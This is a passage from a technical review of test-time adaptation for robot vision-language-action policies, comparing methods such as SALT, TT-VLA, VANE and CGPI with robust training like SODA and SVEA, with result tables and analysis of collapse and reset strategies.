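The main tests used the ten long tasks of LIBERO, with 20 episodes for each combination of task and corruption. Each corruption started between 30% and 70% of the way through the task, affected both cameras and lasted until the end.

| Success (%) | SmolVLA, frozen | SmolVLA, SALT | GR00T, frozen | GR00T, SALT |
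|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 71.5 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Motion blur | 63.0 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 25.0 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Zoom blur | 29.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 63.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.5 | 58.5 | 40.0 | 54.0 |
| Fog | 46.0 | 54.0 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Average of the five | 43.9 | 53.2 | 58.7 | 66.0 |

SALT recovered about a third of the lost success on each model. BID is a fairer comparison than the frozen policy because it also uses the previous plan, though it leaves the main policy's weights unchanged. It samples 16 candidate chunks and picks one partly for its agreement with the leftover part of the previous plan. BID reached 46.0% success on SmolVLA and 63.1% on GR00T, so on GR00T it achieved more than half of SALT's gain without any learning. However, it took 24 to 34 times as long per replan as the frozen policy.

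All five corruptions degrade the image without moving anything in it. The simulated tests don't include changes of viewpoint, which did the most harm on LIBERO-Plus. The idea might also work for those changes, because a plan made just before someone bumps the camera would still be valid.

### Why the leftover works as a target

The researchers replaced SALT's target with several alternatives, kept the rest of the procedure almost unchanged, and compared the results on 1,000 corrupted episodes with SmolVLA. The success rates below for two of the alternatives, the plan from another episode and the shuffled chunk, are calculated from the published counts of episodes won and lost against SALT.

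| Training target | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None (frozen policy) | 43.9 |
| The policy's own prediction from the corrupted image | 42.9 |
| Previous chunk in shuffled order | 41.1 |
| A plan for the same moment from another clean episode | 43.2 |
| Leftover from the current episode (SALT) | 53.2 |
| Prediction from a clean copy of the current image | 56.9 |

Training on a sensible plan helps only if the plan comes from the same episode and is timed correctly. Shifting the leftover by four actions lowered success to the frozen policy's level. The last row uses an image that no real robot would have, so its result is a rough upper limit for this kind of update with a perfect target. SALT comes within four points of that limit.

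A leftover can only carry a clean plan across the change if there was a clean image before it. These results for SmolVLA vary the moment at which the corruption begins:

| Corruption begins | Frozen (%) | SALT (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the first image | 32.5 | 32.9 | 0.4 |
| 10% into the task | 33.5 | 50.0 | 16.5 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 54.1 | 14.1 |
| 50% | 45.1 | 57.0 | 11.9 |
| 75% | 53.9 | 62.5 | 8.6 |

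The frozen policy does about equally badly in the top two rows, but SALT gains 16.5 points in one and almost nothing in the other. Nearly all of this difference comes from a short clean period at the start.

This limits the method more than the main results suggest. If fog arrives during a task and stays all afternoon, SALT can help with that task. It then resets its weights, and the next task begins in fog with no clean plan to learn from. Keeping the adapted weights between tasks might solve this, but the published tests reset them after each task.

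Skipping only the update at the moment of the change, when the target is still a clean plan, still gave 48.9% success, five points above the frozen policy. This gain is hard to explain, because the later targets came mostly from corrupted images and should have been about as useless as when the corruption is there from the start. Perhaps some of it comes from making successive plans agree, as BID does, which may help more when the arm is already in a good position. The updates also have to accumulate, since a single update at the change gave 45.5% and restoring the original weights before each replan gave 45.0%.

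### Deciding when to start, and what it costs

SALT has an *update gate*, a rule for when to allow updates. At each replan, the gate compares the image features with those from the previous replan. If they have changed by more than a threshold set from twenty clean trajectories, it switches updating on for the rest of the episode.

The gate detects corruption only crudely. It switched on in 26.5% of SmolVLA's clean episodes, and with GR00T it never switched on in 246 of the 1,000 corrupted episodes, mostly those with motion blur or fog. False alarms did little harm. Updating at every replan gave 54.5% success under corruption and 69.5% on clean images, compared with 53.2% and 70.5% with the gate. The gate can also miss a change that builds up slowly. Without it, SALT raised success under gradually worsening images from 37.6% to 46.0%.

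The gate saves time, which matters because the robot waits for each new plan. On an H200 processor, SmolVLA takes 135 milliseconds to plan a chunk and 559 milliseconds when it also updates. For GR00T, the times are 140 and 724 milliseconds. With the gate, SmolVLA's average planning time is 1.5 times the frozen policy's on clean images and 2.9 times on corrupted images.

The researchers also ran SmolVLA on a real SO-101 arm, with three tasks and four disruptions: artificial blur, artificial fog, room lights switched off, and a mesh over the overhead camera. They ran 20 trials of each combination. The table shows the total number of full successes.

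| Task | Frozen, undisturbed | Frozen | BID | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put two toy cats in cups | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 6 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Put a block in a drawer and close it | 10 of 20 | 17 of 80 | 25 of 80 | 31 of 80 |
| Stack one block, put another in a cup | 4 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| All three | 30 of 60 | 21 of 240 | 32 of 240 | 47 of 240 |

SALT more than doubled the number of full successes, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between SALT and BID is less certain. Even with SALT, the arm completed only about 20% of the disturbed trials, compared with 50% of the undisturbed ones.

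The paper's main measure gives partial credit, and SALT raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.61. Some of this credit may not reflect adaptation. Touching the first toy cat scores 0.25, and the disruption began about 30% of the way through a normal trial, so the arm could sometimes have scored points before the disruption.

On this arm, the policy executes 25 actions between plans at 30 per second, which is 0.83 seconds of movement. If an update took as long as on the H200, the arm would pause for more than half a second each time. A pause that long is acceptable for putting a block in a drawer but not for catching a falling object.

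### Practising in the new setting first

*WorldAgen* (Wan, Wang et al., 2026) trains one network to choose actions and predict the next images. Before starting a task in a new setting, the robot collects training data by moving at random. LoRA updates to the shared layers then reduce the image-prediction error, while the action head stays frozen. On a single consumer graphics card, sampling and training take two minutes per scene on LIBERO and eight minutes per task on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark.

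The gains were small. On CALVIN, where the robot attempts five instructions in a row, the average number completed rose from 3.87 to 3.93. On ten long LIBERO tasks, success rose from 75.5% to 79.0%, but two tasks account for more than the whole increase and another got worse. CALVIN scores fell slightly when the training data grew from 204 samples to 340. Wan and colleagues suspect that the network had begun to fit the images at the expense of the actions. When they added noise to the images, the adapted model scored 3.90 on CALVIN and 78.0% on LIBERO, but they compared these results with the unadapted model's scores on clean images, so the test doesn't show how much adaptation helps against noise.

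*Juno* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of failures. The policy shouldn't imitate a failed attempt, but the attempt still shows accurately how each action changed the scene. *Juno* collects 40 attempts in the new setting and trains a world model on all of them. It then freezes the world model and retrains the policy on only the successful attempts, using LoRA and a fully trainable action head. Unlike *MoVie*, it can let the features change, because the policy learns the new ones afterwards.

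On a real robot arm, success rose from 8 to 13 out of 20 with image noise and from 11 to 14 out of 20 under changing light. Even combined, these results could be due to chance. The method goes beyond self-supervision because a person or another system has to judge which attempts succeeded. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) likewise combines LoRA updates with a separately trained verifier.

### When another model estimates the reward

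A further step is to bring back reinforcement learning, with a second model in place of the missing reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use a pretrained model called VLAC, which looks at the images and the instruction and estimates how much of the task is complete. If that estimate is p_t, between 0 and 1, the reward for one action is the progress it made:

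r_t = p_t − p_{t−1}

Every eight steps, their method TT-VLA (easily confused with TTT-VLA) makes actions with positive rewards more likely and actions with negative rewards less likely. It limits each change by maximising

min(q r_t, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) r_t)

where q is the action's new probability divided by its old one. LoRA holds the updated parameters.

Standard reinforcement learning would also estimate future reward, but here that can cancel the signal. Suppose the expected future reward is all the progress that remains, 1 − p. An action's advantage, the amount by which it beats expectations, is then

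(p_t − p_{t−1}) + (1 − p_t) − (1 − p_{t−1}) = 0

Any progress an action makes reduces the remaining progress by the same amount, so counting both would make every action look average. Liu and colleagues therefore use only the immediate reward. This favours actions that make visible progress at once, and could penalise a necessary detour, such as moving a cup out of the way.

They tested four VLA models in simulation with new table surfaces, shifting textures and image noise. Average success under these visual changes rose from 29.9% to 33.8% for the weakest model and from 78.3% to 80.0% for the strongest. The other two gained 2.1 and 0.8 points. These gains are modest and similar in size to those of TTT-VLA and T3VF, though the tests differ.

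Liu and colleagues conclude that self-supervised objectives don't readily transfer to VLA models, based on a comparison with TLM, a method for language models. With one model on unfamiliar tables, TLM scored 52.5% and TT-VLA scored 57.1%. But their version of TLM trains the model to predict the words of the instruction, which has little to do with how the table looks. Its lower score is therefore weak evidence against objectives based on images, joint readings or planned actions.

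The two kinds of method also suit different models. TT-VLA needs the probability of each action, which models that choose among discrete action tokens provide directly. Flow-matching models such as SmolVLA don't readily provide this probability, but SALT can train them with their own loss. EVOLVE-VLA, an earlier method that also rewards estimated progress, compares several attempts at the same situation, but Liu and colleagues point out that a real robot can't put the objects back after each attempt.

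An estimated reward is much more closely tied to the task than image prediction is, but a model still has to infer it from a camera image. Liu and colleagues warn that imperfect rewards could lead to unintended or unsafe behaviour, and recommend limits on the robot's actions and human monitoring. The estimator may handle a change in lighting no better than the policy does. If it mistakes a reflection on an empty plate for the banana the robot was supposed to put there, the update will reinforce whatever movement the arm had just made.

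## Keeping continual updates from damaging the policy

A robot's policy decides where the arm goes, so a bad update changes what the camera sees, and the next update trains on those images. A bad update to an image classifier may make it mislabel the next photograph but doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

A robot's own experience is also narrow training data. Training in simulation can use data from many robots at once, but a deployed robot sees only its own surroundings, and Alfarra and colleagues point out that its consecutive observations are strongly correlated. At ten frames a second, a hundred frames from the pushing arm cover ten seconds at one table. An update can fit those frames closely and still make the policy worse at what it has to do next.

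Self-supervised losses contain no term for the task or safety. If an update improves the network's predictions but brings the gripper closer to someone's hand, the loss still goes down.

### From one bad update to a failed task

Suppose a shadow crosses the table as PAD's arm approaches the cube. The shadow's moving edge causes an error in the estimate of the arm's action, and the update adjusts the encoder's filters to reduce that error. The new features place the cube slightly too far left. The control head hasn't changed, so it steers left and the gripper misses the cube.

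The next training examples show a gripper moving over bare table. The encoder can support good action predictions on these images without representing the cube, so nothing pushes the cube's features back to the values that the control head learned to use. The arm drifts further left until it reaches the end of its range. There the policy sends the same command at every step while the image stays still. The correct answer for every training example is now "left", so the second head can learn to predict "left" every time. The loss ends up near zero, although the arm is stuck and the cube hasn't moved.

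PAD mostly avoided this kind of failure in its own tests, even in episodes ten times the normal length. But Bodnar and colleagues saw a decline over 50,000 moves, which suggests that PAD's test episodes were too short to be conclusive.

### Collapse in long runs

Researchers who adapt image classifiers say a network has collapsed when it becomes less accurate than it was before adaptation. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes the typical case, in which the network assigns every image to one of a few classes.

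The usual tests were once too short to reveal this. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) replaced a standard stream of 750,000 corrupted photographs with streams of 7.5 million, in which one kind of corruption gradually gives way to another, as fog might turn to rain. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent on the short stream and on long streams of similar difficulty.

| Method | How it adapts | Short stream | Long streams |
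|---|---|---|---|
| None | No updates | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Tent | Minimises entropy | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | Learns from a moving average of its own weights, and restores 0.1% of weights at every step | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| ETA | Minimises entropy, skipping uncertain and repetitive predictions | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | ETA with a penalty for moving away from the original weights | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps | 46.5 | 38.9 |

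ETA was the best of the existing methods on the short stream but did far worse than the unadapted network on the long ones. EATA did not collapse on the long streams, but on a vision transformer, a type of network that many VLA models use as their encoder, it scored 38.5%, below the unadapted network's 42.0%.

Press and colleagues found that entropy minimisation makes the weights grow, but the explosive growth begins only after accuracy has collapsed, which is too late for it to serve as an early warning.

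Many methods, including CoTTA, try to prevent collapse with a *teacher*, a second copy of the network that supplies the training targets. After each update to the adapting network, the student, the teacher moves slightly towards it:

θ_teacher ← β θ_teacher + (1 − β) θ_student

The usual value of β is 0.999. After n steps, the original weights make up βⁿ of the average, which is half after 693 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. The student's errors gradually enter the teacher and then return to the student in its training targets.

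Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that averaging the teacher's weights only delays collapse. With CoTTA's loss alone, a student with an averaged teacher scored 27.3% on one pass through a set of corrupted photographs but 7.9% over twenty passes. With a frozen teacher, it scored 31.3% over the twenty passes. The original network scored 18.0%. With the full CoTTA method, a slower average (β = 0.9999) did better than a frozen teacher over twenty passes but much worse over a hundred.

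Three of the four teacher-based methods did even worse with small batches, which is a concern for a robot that updates on every new frame, because its batch size is one. Across five long tests, CoTTA's average accuracy was 42.7% with batches of 64 images and 16.9% with batches of ten.

### Updating a robot's policy online

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of TTT-VLA that updated the latent prompt on each new sample as it arrived, instead of on stored attempts, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. Success fell by a large margin, and the prompt tended to collapse. They suspect batch size is the cause, since sharing a prompt between tasks had made little difference.

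Their comparison can't confirm this. The stored-data version used batches of 128 and a learning rate a hundred times higher, and it collected all its data with the frozen policy, so no update could affect later training examples. Any of these differences could explain the result. Online updates are clearly risky, but Ji and colleagues saw no collapse when they also updated a prompt with batches of one and the same learning rate, on a different VLA model. With the same kind of training signal as TTT-VLA, success rose from 64.3% to 64.7%.

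Confidence-based updates can be just as harmful when a policy chooses its own path. *Credit-Guided Policy Improvement for Test-Time Adaptive Vision-Language Navigation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tent lowered one navigation policy's success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 30.4% to 23.7%, but made almost no difference with a second policy.

The best evidence that feedback itself does damage comes from language models. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) had models write long texts and take a training step on each new passage they wrote. They compared these with models that read their own output but discarded the updates, and tested both on human-written text. Keeping the updates raised the smallest model's prediction loss by 3.01 nats, so it gave the correct next word or word fragment about a twentieth of the probability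 it otherwise would have. The loss rose by 6.00 nats in a medium-sized model and 0.40 in the largest.

Luo and colleagues then had a frozen copy of the model generate the text while a separate copy trained on it. The training copy still learned from generated text and made just as many updates, but it could no longer influence its future training data. This removed over 98% of the damage in both models they tested.

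The effect may be weaker in robots. A language model generates all of its training text, while a robot's images come from the physical world, which the policy affects only through its actions. But Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern in agents that choose actions. In a simulated online shop, agents succeeded in 16.0% of tasks without updates, in 10.5% when they kept training on their own actions, and in 18.0% when the researchers cut the feedback. In simulated household tasks, two of the three runs that kept every update failed all 134 unfamiliar tasks.

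### Resets and what they erase

The simplest safeguard is to restore the trained weights at intervals, which keeps errors from accumulating indefinitely. In Press and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 steps, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 steps, and 46.4% with resets every 2,000 steps. Resetting too often wastes time on relearning, while waiting a little too long lowered accuracy only slightly in these tests.

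ETA recovers quickly from a reset because it reaches its best accuracy after about 200 steps. At that pace, a VLA model that makes only a few dozen decisions per trial would never finish adapting if it reset after every trial.

In two experiments, resets erased roughly half of the benefit of updating the model. Resetting Luo and colleagues' smallest model after every eight passages removed 94% of the damage but kept only 44% of the benefit of training on real text. Li and colleagues' method raised navigation success from 30.4% to 34.7% when it kept its changes between episodes, but only to 32.6% when it was reset before each episode. SALT resets after every task, so it may also lose useful learning when fog lasts from one task to the next.

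Lim and colleagues object that fixed schedules reset the network whether or not it is close to collapse. Their method determines when to reset and which parts of the network to restore, then tries to recover important knowledge that the reset removed. Unlike a fixed schedule, it depends on an estimate of how close the network is to collapse.

### Limits on what an update can change

Another approach is to update only a few parameters. TTT-VLA adapts only its prompt, yet the prompt still collapsed online, so having few adjustable parameters isn't enough. The policy uses the prompt at every step, so a bad prompt can spoil every action.

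Limiting how far the weights move doesn't guarantee that the model avoids damage either. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on a frozen copy's text moved further from its original weights than the model trained on its own text (a relative change of 0.0139 versus 0.0086), but suffered far less damage. EATA's penalty on weight changes failed to protect the vision transformer, and on the short stream it lowered accuracy by two points compared with ETA.

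A limit on the outputs gives a firmer guarantee. Li and colleagues freeze the navigation policy and add a small network that adjusts its scores for the available moves:

new score = old score + α tanh(r)

Here r is the small network's output and α is a fixed number. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no score can change by more than α, and the odds between any two moves can change by a factor of at most e^(2α). If the frozen policy strongly prefers a door to a staircase, a small α preserves that preference however the small network is updated. But the updates also can't correct a strong preference that is wrong.

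Freezing the teacher similarly limits change. It prevented most of the collapses that Sójka and colleagues saw, but it reduced CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4% in a long test where the original method had worked well.

Alfarra and colleagues address the correlated data by having their walking robots store about 16,000 observations and make one update every 128 steps, using 2,000 of them. The updates remained useful as conditions steadily worsened, and when the simulated robots returned to flat ground, they immediately performed as well as the original policy. At 50 steps a second, the real robot could make about 94 updates in its four minutes of adaptation.

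The observations in those tests contain 49 numbers each, so the memory takes up only three megabytes. The same number of PAD's 100-by-100 colour images would take up about 480 megabytes. Mixing old and new images also slows the response to a sudden change, because most of the stored images show the scene before the change.

### Testing an update before using it

A gate controls when the policy updates, but doesn't measure whether a particular update helped. VANE, Ji and colleagues' method, uses a gate, then tests each update on later observations before letting it control the robot.

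VANE adapts a bank of eight latent prompts, which together contain 131,072 numbers. For each image and instruction, a small frozen network picks two prompts and blends them. Ji and colleagues chose this design because adapting a single shared prompt had lowered success on the spoon task by 5.7 points, though it raised success on the carrot task by 2.1 points.

The training signal is a prediction of what the camera will see eight steps later. VANE predicts the features that V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video encoder, will compute from that image, instead of predicting its pixels. The encoder stays frozen, so the adapting prompts can't make the task trivial by changing the targets. An update then goes through these steps:

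```
choose an action with the live prompts
if the model's attention has shifted unusually:
    copy the prompts and take one training step on the copy
keep acting with the live prompts
on each of the next 4 prediction pairs:
    compare the errors of the live and the candidate prompts
keep the candidate if
    its error on the selected image regions is lower on average,
    its error over the whole image is no higher, and
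    it does better on at least 3 of the 4 pairs
otherwise discard it
```

The attention test compares the model's attention from one step to the next. In Ji and colleagues' example, attention shifted most when the gripper touched the object, closed on it and lifted it. The training step concentrates on the 32 image regions that received the most attention. In the comparison, both sets of prompts get the same images and random noise, so chance differences in sampling can't decide the result. If the episode ends before the test is complete, VANE discards the candidate.

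Since the live prompts control the arm throughout the test, a candidate update can't influence the images used to evaluate it. This breaks the feedback loop for each update until VANE accepts it.

Ji and colleagues compared several update rules on the WidowX tasks in SimplerEnv, using the same trained model with a single prompt:

| Rule | Success (%) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 67.5 | 0 |
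| Update on every new pair | 67.5 | 45,824 |
| Update when attention shifts, keep every candidate | 67.3 | not reported |
| Update when attention shifts, keep only candidates that pass | 69.0 | 612 |

The attention gate alone didn't help. Adding the test raised success by 1.7 points, even though only 19.4% of candidates passed. The tests needed 4,831 forward passes, which took much less computation than the roughly 45,000 training steps they replaced.

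Some of the 1.5-point gain over the frozen model may be chance, because the accepted updates were very small and Ji and colleagues give no error bars. About 119 updates took effect (19.4% of 612 candidates). The optimiser, AdamW, typically changes each number by roughly the learning rate per step, which here is 10⁻⁷, so all 119 together could move a number in the prompt by only about 0.00001. The prompt's random values before training had a standard deviation of 0.02. Such a small shift could still change a close decision.

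The full results show how much of VANE's performance comes from training. "State" means the model predicts the robot's current position, as in TTT-VLA, and "future" means it predicts later image features. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | WidowX, frozen | WidowX, every pair | WidowX, tested | Google Robot, frozen | Google Robot, every pair | Google Robot, tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
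| State, one prompt | 64.3 | 64.7 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| State, prompt bank | 67.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 72.3 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
| Future, one prompt | 67.5 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| Future, prompt bank (full VANE) | 70.7 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.4 |

On WidowX, the new training signal and the prompt bank raised success from 64.3% to 70.7% before any adaptation. Tested updates then added half a percentage point. Ji and colleagues measure their headline gain of 3.2 points by comparing the complete system with a simpler adapted one, so most of that gain also comes from the design of the trained model.

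Tested updates improved all four models on WidowX, which is better evidence for the test than any single model's result. On the Google Robot, they helped three models slightly and hurt one. The simplest model had the best result there, and its tested updates did no better than updating on every pair.

### Deciding which changes should last

A navigation robot can use its progress through a building as a more direct signal. In Li and colleagues' method, Credit-Guided Policy Improvement (CGPI), the robot follows written instructions such as "Go to the small spa room with the white painted walls". After each move, CGPI scores the new view for signs of the goal, progress, agreement with the instruction, and risk. The move's *credit*, A, is this score minus the average score expected across the available moves under the frozen policy.

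If A is positive, CGPI proposes an update that makes the same move more likely in a similar situation. If it is negative, the update makes the move less likely. To decide whether to keep the proposed change, CGPI looks back at recent moves with clear credit and computes

J = average of A_i log π(a_i | s_i)

where π(a_i | s_i) is the probability of move a_i in situation s_i. J rises when the policy favours moves that earned positive credit and avoids those that earned negative credit. CGPI keeps the change only if it raises J by a set amount and leaves the policy close enough to the frozen one. The move that prompted the change doesn't count in its own test.

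On REVERIE, a benchmark in which agents look for objects in simulated buildings, CGPI raised one policy's success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 47.0% to 58.8%. Without the test, when every proposed change was kept, the rate was 57.4%. The test therefore added 1.4 points, and most of the improvement came from the credit signal.

CGPI kept 61.3% of proposed changes, about three times VANE's rate. To check these choices, Li and colleagues copied the simulation at each decision and ran it forward with and without the change, measuring the true distance to the goal. Of the changes CGPI kept, 74% helped over the next few steps, compared with 55% when it kept every change. Of those it rejected, 72% would have done harm. Li and colleagues also ran CGPI on a real four-legged robot, but they show only three successful trips and give no success rate.

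### What a check on the training loss can't detect

VANE uses the same kind of prediction error to propose updates and to test them. The test can catch an update that fits one moment and fails on the next, but it can't catch one that improves predictions while making the robot's actions worse. For both sets of prompts, VANE predicts the future from the same neutral placeholder action and compares only the image errors, so the actions that the candidate would choose are first tested when it takes control of the arm.

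The cart whose camera reads one unit too high shows how such an error could pass. Its action predictions are already perfect, but it stops at 3 instead of 4. If an update added another unit to every feature, the predictions would still be perfect, but the cart would stop at 2. VANE requires some improvement, so it would reject this shift alone, but it could accept an update that also slightly improved the prediction of something else.

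CGPI's test is closer to the task, but it uses the same scoring functions that proposed the change. If those functions score a white-walled bathroom as the spa room, the stored moves can contain the same error, and the test will favour changes that lead the robot to the bathroom. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the credit had the wrong sign for 15% of the moves that triggered a proposal.

The test data can also be too narrow. VANE's four prediction pairs come from the moments just after the proposal, so they usually show the same objects in the same light. VANE never goes back to earlier scenes, so each accepted update could help at the current table while a long series of them slowly makes the policy worse at others. CGPI's memory of recent moves reduces this problem but has a fixed size.

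Rare failures are the hardest to catch with so few examples. Late in Luo and colleagues' runs, training on a passage typically did almost no harm, but 12 of 72 comparisons showed severe damage, all from four of the 24 source texts. An average over a handful of observations could easily miss such failures, and even a good average is little reassurance when a rare failure could injure someone, for example if a gripper closes on a hand.

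Luo and colleagues got better results when they tested updates on data the model had not produced. On generated text, their smallest model kept only 22 of 936 updates and was about as accurate as with no updates. On real text, it kept 89 of 113. In the simulated shop, they tested each update against the task's own reward and kept 10 of 180, which raised success to 18.5%, compared with 16.0% for the agent that never updated. A robot pushing a cube on someone's table has no such reward, so its updates can't be tested this way.

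## Adaptation compared with policies trained to be robust

A frozen policy can't collapse or train itself on its own mistakes, so updating a policy during deployment is worth the risk only if it outperforms the best frozen policy that engineers could train in advance. PAD's experiments don't show whether it does, because their domain-randomization baseline was weak. Two later methods made training on varied images work better. The first, from two of the PAD researchers, came out in the same year as PAD.

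### The case for each

Hansen and colleagues argue that adapting a policy to the environment it is deployed in works better than training it for every environment it might encounter. They note that changes in the environment are hard to predict, and warn that varying the wrong things during training can do more harm than good.

The case for invariance is that much of what changes in an image doesn't affect which action is right. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, argue that an encoder should keep physical quantities and how objects interact, and discard backgrounds and lighting. One policy can then work in new environments without any data from them. Hansen and Wang agree that more visual variety in training makes reinforcement learning harder, but they attribute this to how earlier methods added it.

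The main disagreement is about how closely the training variations must resemble the change that the robot later meets, and experiments can test that.

### How soft and stabilised augmentation work

*Data augmentation* means training on altered copies of images. Two strong alterations recur in this work. *Random convolution* changes the image's colours by passing it through a filter with random weights. *Random overlay* blends the image equally with a photograph from a collection of 1.8 million.

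Training directly on randomly convolved images can make reinforcement learning fail. On a simulated pushing task, plain SAC reached an average return of 14.5 in the training scene, but only 0.2 when trained on these images.

Hansen and Wang's method, soft data augmentation (SODA), keeps the altered images out of the reinforcement learning. Suppose the camera shows the cube on a table, and the overlay blends in a photograph of a street. The control head learns only from the clean image. A second loss trains the encoder on the blended one:

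```
ẑ      = h(g(f(blended image)))
z*     = g′(f′(clean image))
L_SODA = ‖ẑ/‖ẑ‖ − z*/‖z*‖‖²
```

Here f is the encoder, g compresses its output to 100 numbers, and h is a small network trained to predict the clean image's features from the blended image's features. The targets come from f′ and g′, which are slow-moving averages of f and g. The blended-in photograph changes from sample to sample and carries no information about the clean features, so the encoder learns to ignore it. The control head also benefits because it uses the same encoder.

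An encoder that gave every image the same features would also satisfy this loss. Reinforcement learning discourages this during training, because a policy with constant features can't earn much reward. Self-supervised updates during deployment don't use reward, so they lack this safeguard.

With convolved images, SODA scored 14.4 on the pushing task in the training scene, about the same as plain SAC. On five DMControl tasks with video backgrounds, SODA with convolution averaged 583, while SAC trained directly on the convolved images averaged 277. The gap was smaller with overlay, where SODA averaged 810 and SAC averaged 743.

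Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, traced the instability to the critic. The critic's target for a push is the immediate reward plus an estimate of what the next situation is worth. If training recolours the next image, that estimate varies with the colour. The same push then gets a different target each time, and the errors carry over into later targets. Their method, SVEA, computes the target from clean images only:

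```
q      = r + γ max Q′(s′, a′)
L_SVEA = ½ (Q(s, a) − q)² + ½ (Q(altered s, a) − q)²
```

Q is the critic, Q′ is a slowly updated copy of it, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor, set to 0.99. The maximum is over the next action a′. The clean image s and its altered copy share one target, so the critic learns that recolouring the table doesn't change the value of a push. The policy trains only on clean images and uses the critic's encoder.

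On Walker walk with strongly altered colours, SVEA scored 760. Altering the next image as well during training lowered the score to 605, and leaving out the clean copies lowered it to 569. Training without any strong alterations gave 520. These are means over five seeds with standard deviations of up to about 150, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

The method made a much larger difference to a vision transformer trained from scratch. Without strong augmentation, that network scored 920 in the training scene and 94 with new colours. With SVEA, it scored 918 and 877.

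### Scores on the shared benchmark

Hansen and Wang also built the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which has two levels of colour change and two of video. The easier video test changes only the sky, and the harder one also changes the floor. The table gives mean returns over five tasks. SODA and SVEA both use overlay, and the plain policy is SAC with random crops. The frozen scores come from PAD's original paper, which reports the same PAD results for those two tests.

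| Change | Plain policy | PAD's network, frozen | PAD | SODA | SVEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild colours | 744 | not reported | 808 | 891 | not tested |
| Strong colours | 568 | 592 | 652 | 826 | 889 |
| Video in the sky | 521 | 610 | 660 | 810 | 848 |
| Video everywhere | 106 | not reported | 123 | 442 | 468 |

PAD's updates added 60 points under strong colours and 50 with video in the sky. SVEA, which made no updates, scored 237 and 188 points higher than PAD in those tests. In the hardest test, PAD did about as well as policies with no defence. Another plain policy, trained with small random shifts instead of crops, scored 139 there. PAD's result in that test fits Yoneda and colleagues' suspicion that predicting actions doesn't bring badly shifted features back to where they were in training.

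But the lead depends on the choice of alteration. With random convolution, SODA scored 850 under strong colours, 198 points above PAD, but only 583 with video in the sky, 77 points below PAD. SVEA's lead with video in the sky shrank to 27 points. Hansen and Wang suggest that convolution covers fewer kinds of variation, such as changes of texture. Overlay worked well even on recoloured scenes that look nothing like blended photographs. So people have to choose a broad enough kind of variation, but they don't have to guess the exact change.

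Robust training also left a large gap in manipulation between success rates in the training scene and in altered ones. Hansen, Su and Wang tested a simulated arm with the camera position, colours, lighting and background all randomised. On the pushing task, SVEA succeeded in 72% of attempts in the training scene and 48% in the altered ones. The version without strong augmentation fell from 76% to 26%.

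These scores are now out of date. David Bertoin and colleagues introduced SGQN, a frozen policy, in 2022, and it averages 748 in the hardest video test. *Dream to Generalize* (2025), which first appeared at a conference in 2023, trains a robust world model and performs about as well as SGQN on the three tasks for which both have scores. *VIGOR* (2026) continues this line of work and also uses a learned model of the environment.

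In Zhou and colleagues' 2025 comparison, their own adaptive method, SCMA, has the highest average score (841), but without rewards it scores lower than frozen SGQN on all five tasks. SCMA's scores also come from the last episode of adaptation, so they leave out how badly the policy performed while it was learning, whereas a frozen policy performs at its reported level from the first episode.

SGQN's average fell to 276 when Zhou and colleagues masked a quarter of each image. Of the four changes they tested, this was the only one under which SCMA without rewards did better than SGQN.

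### Navigation with a damaged camera

In the navigation tests of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, updates based on action prediction hurt performance throughout, while rotation updates had mixed results. The tests also included a policy trained on randomly cropped, shifted and recoloured images and then frozen. The last column shows results for training on the true reward with the same number of moves. All figures are success rates in per cent.

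| Camera image | Plain policy | Trained on altered images | Rotation updates | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8 | 98.5 | 94.6 | not tested |
| Narrower view | 42.5 | 71.7 | 50.6 | 72.9 |
| Out of focus | 75.9 | 81.3 | 79.2 | 97.2 |
| Cracked lens | 82.1 | 88.4 | 60.4 | 96.5 |
| Spattered lens | 33.6 | 23.9 | 61.1 | 91.8 |

A narrower view is similar to a crop, and training on crops did almost as well as training on the reward. Spatter doesn't resemble any of the three alterations. With spatter, augmentation made the policy worse, and updating was clearly better. This result is the best evidence for Hansen and colleagues' argument about unforeseen changes, although it comes from one kind of damage and one self-supervised task.

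An agent that also had a depth camera did better than either approach, succeeding in 98.9% of episodes with the spattered lens. The tests left the depth image clean, though, and real mud might cover both sensors.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also changed how the robot moved, but they measured only the resulting loss in performance. Success was 95.7% with a steady drift to one side and 92.8% with constant errors in the length of each move and turn. When the robot could no longer turn in one direction, success fell to 20.6%. A robot that can't turn left could still make a 30-degree left turn by turning right 30 degrees eleven times. PAD would be unlikely to learn this, since it leaves the control head fixed.

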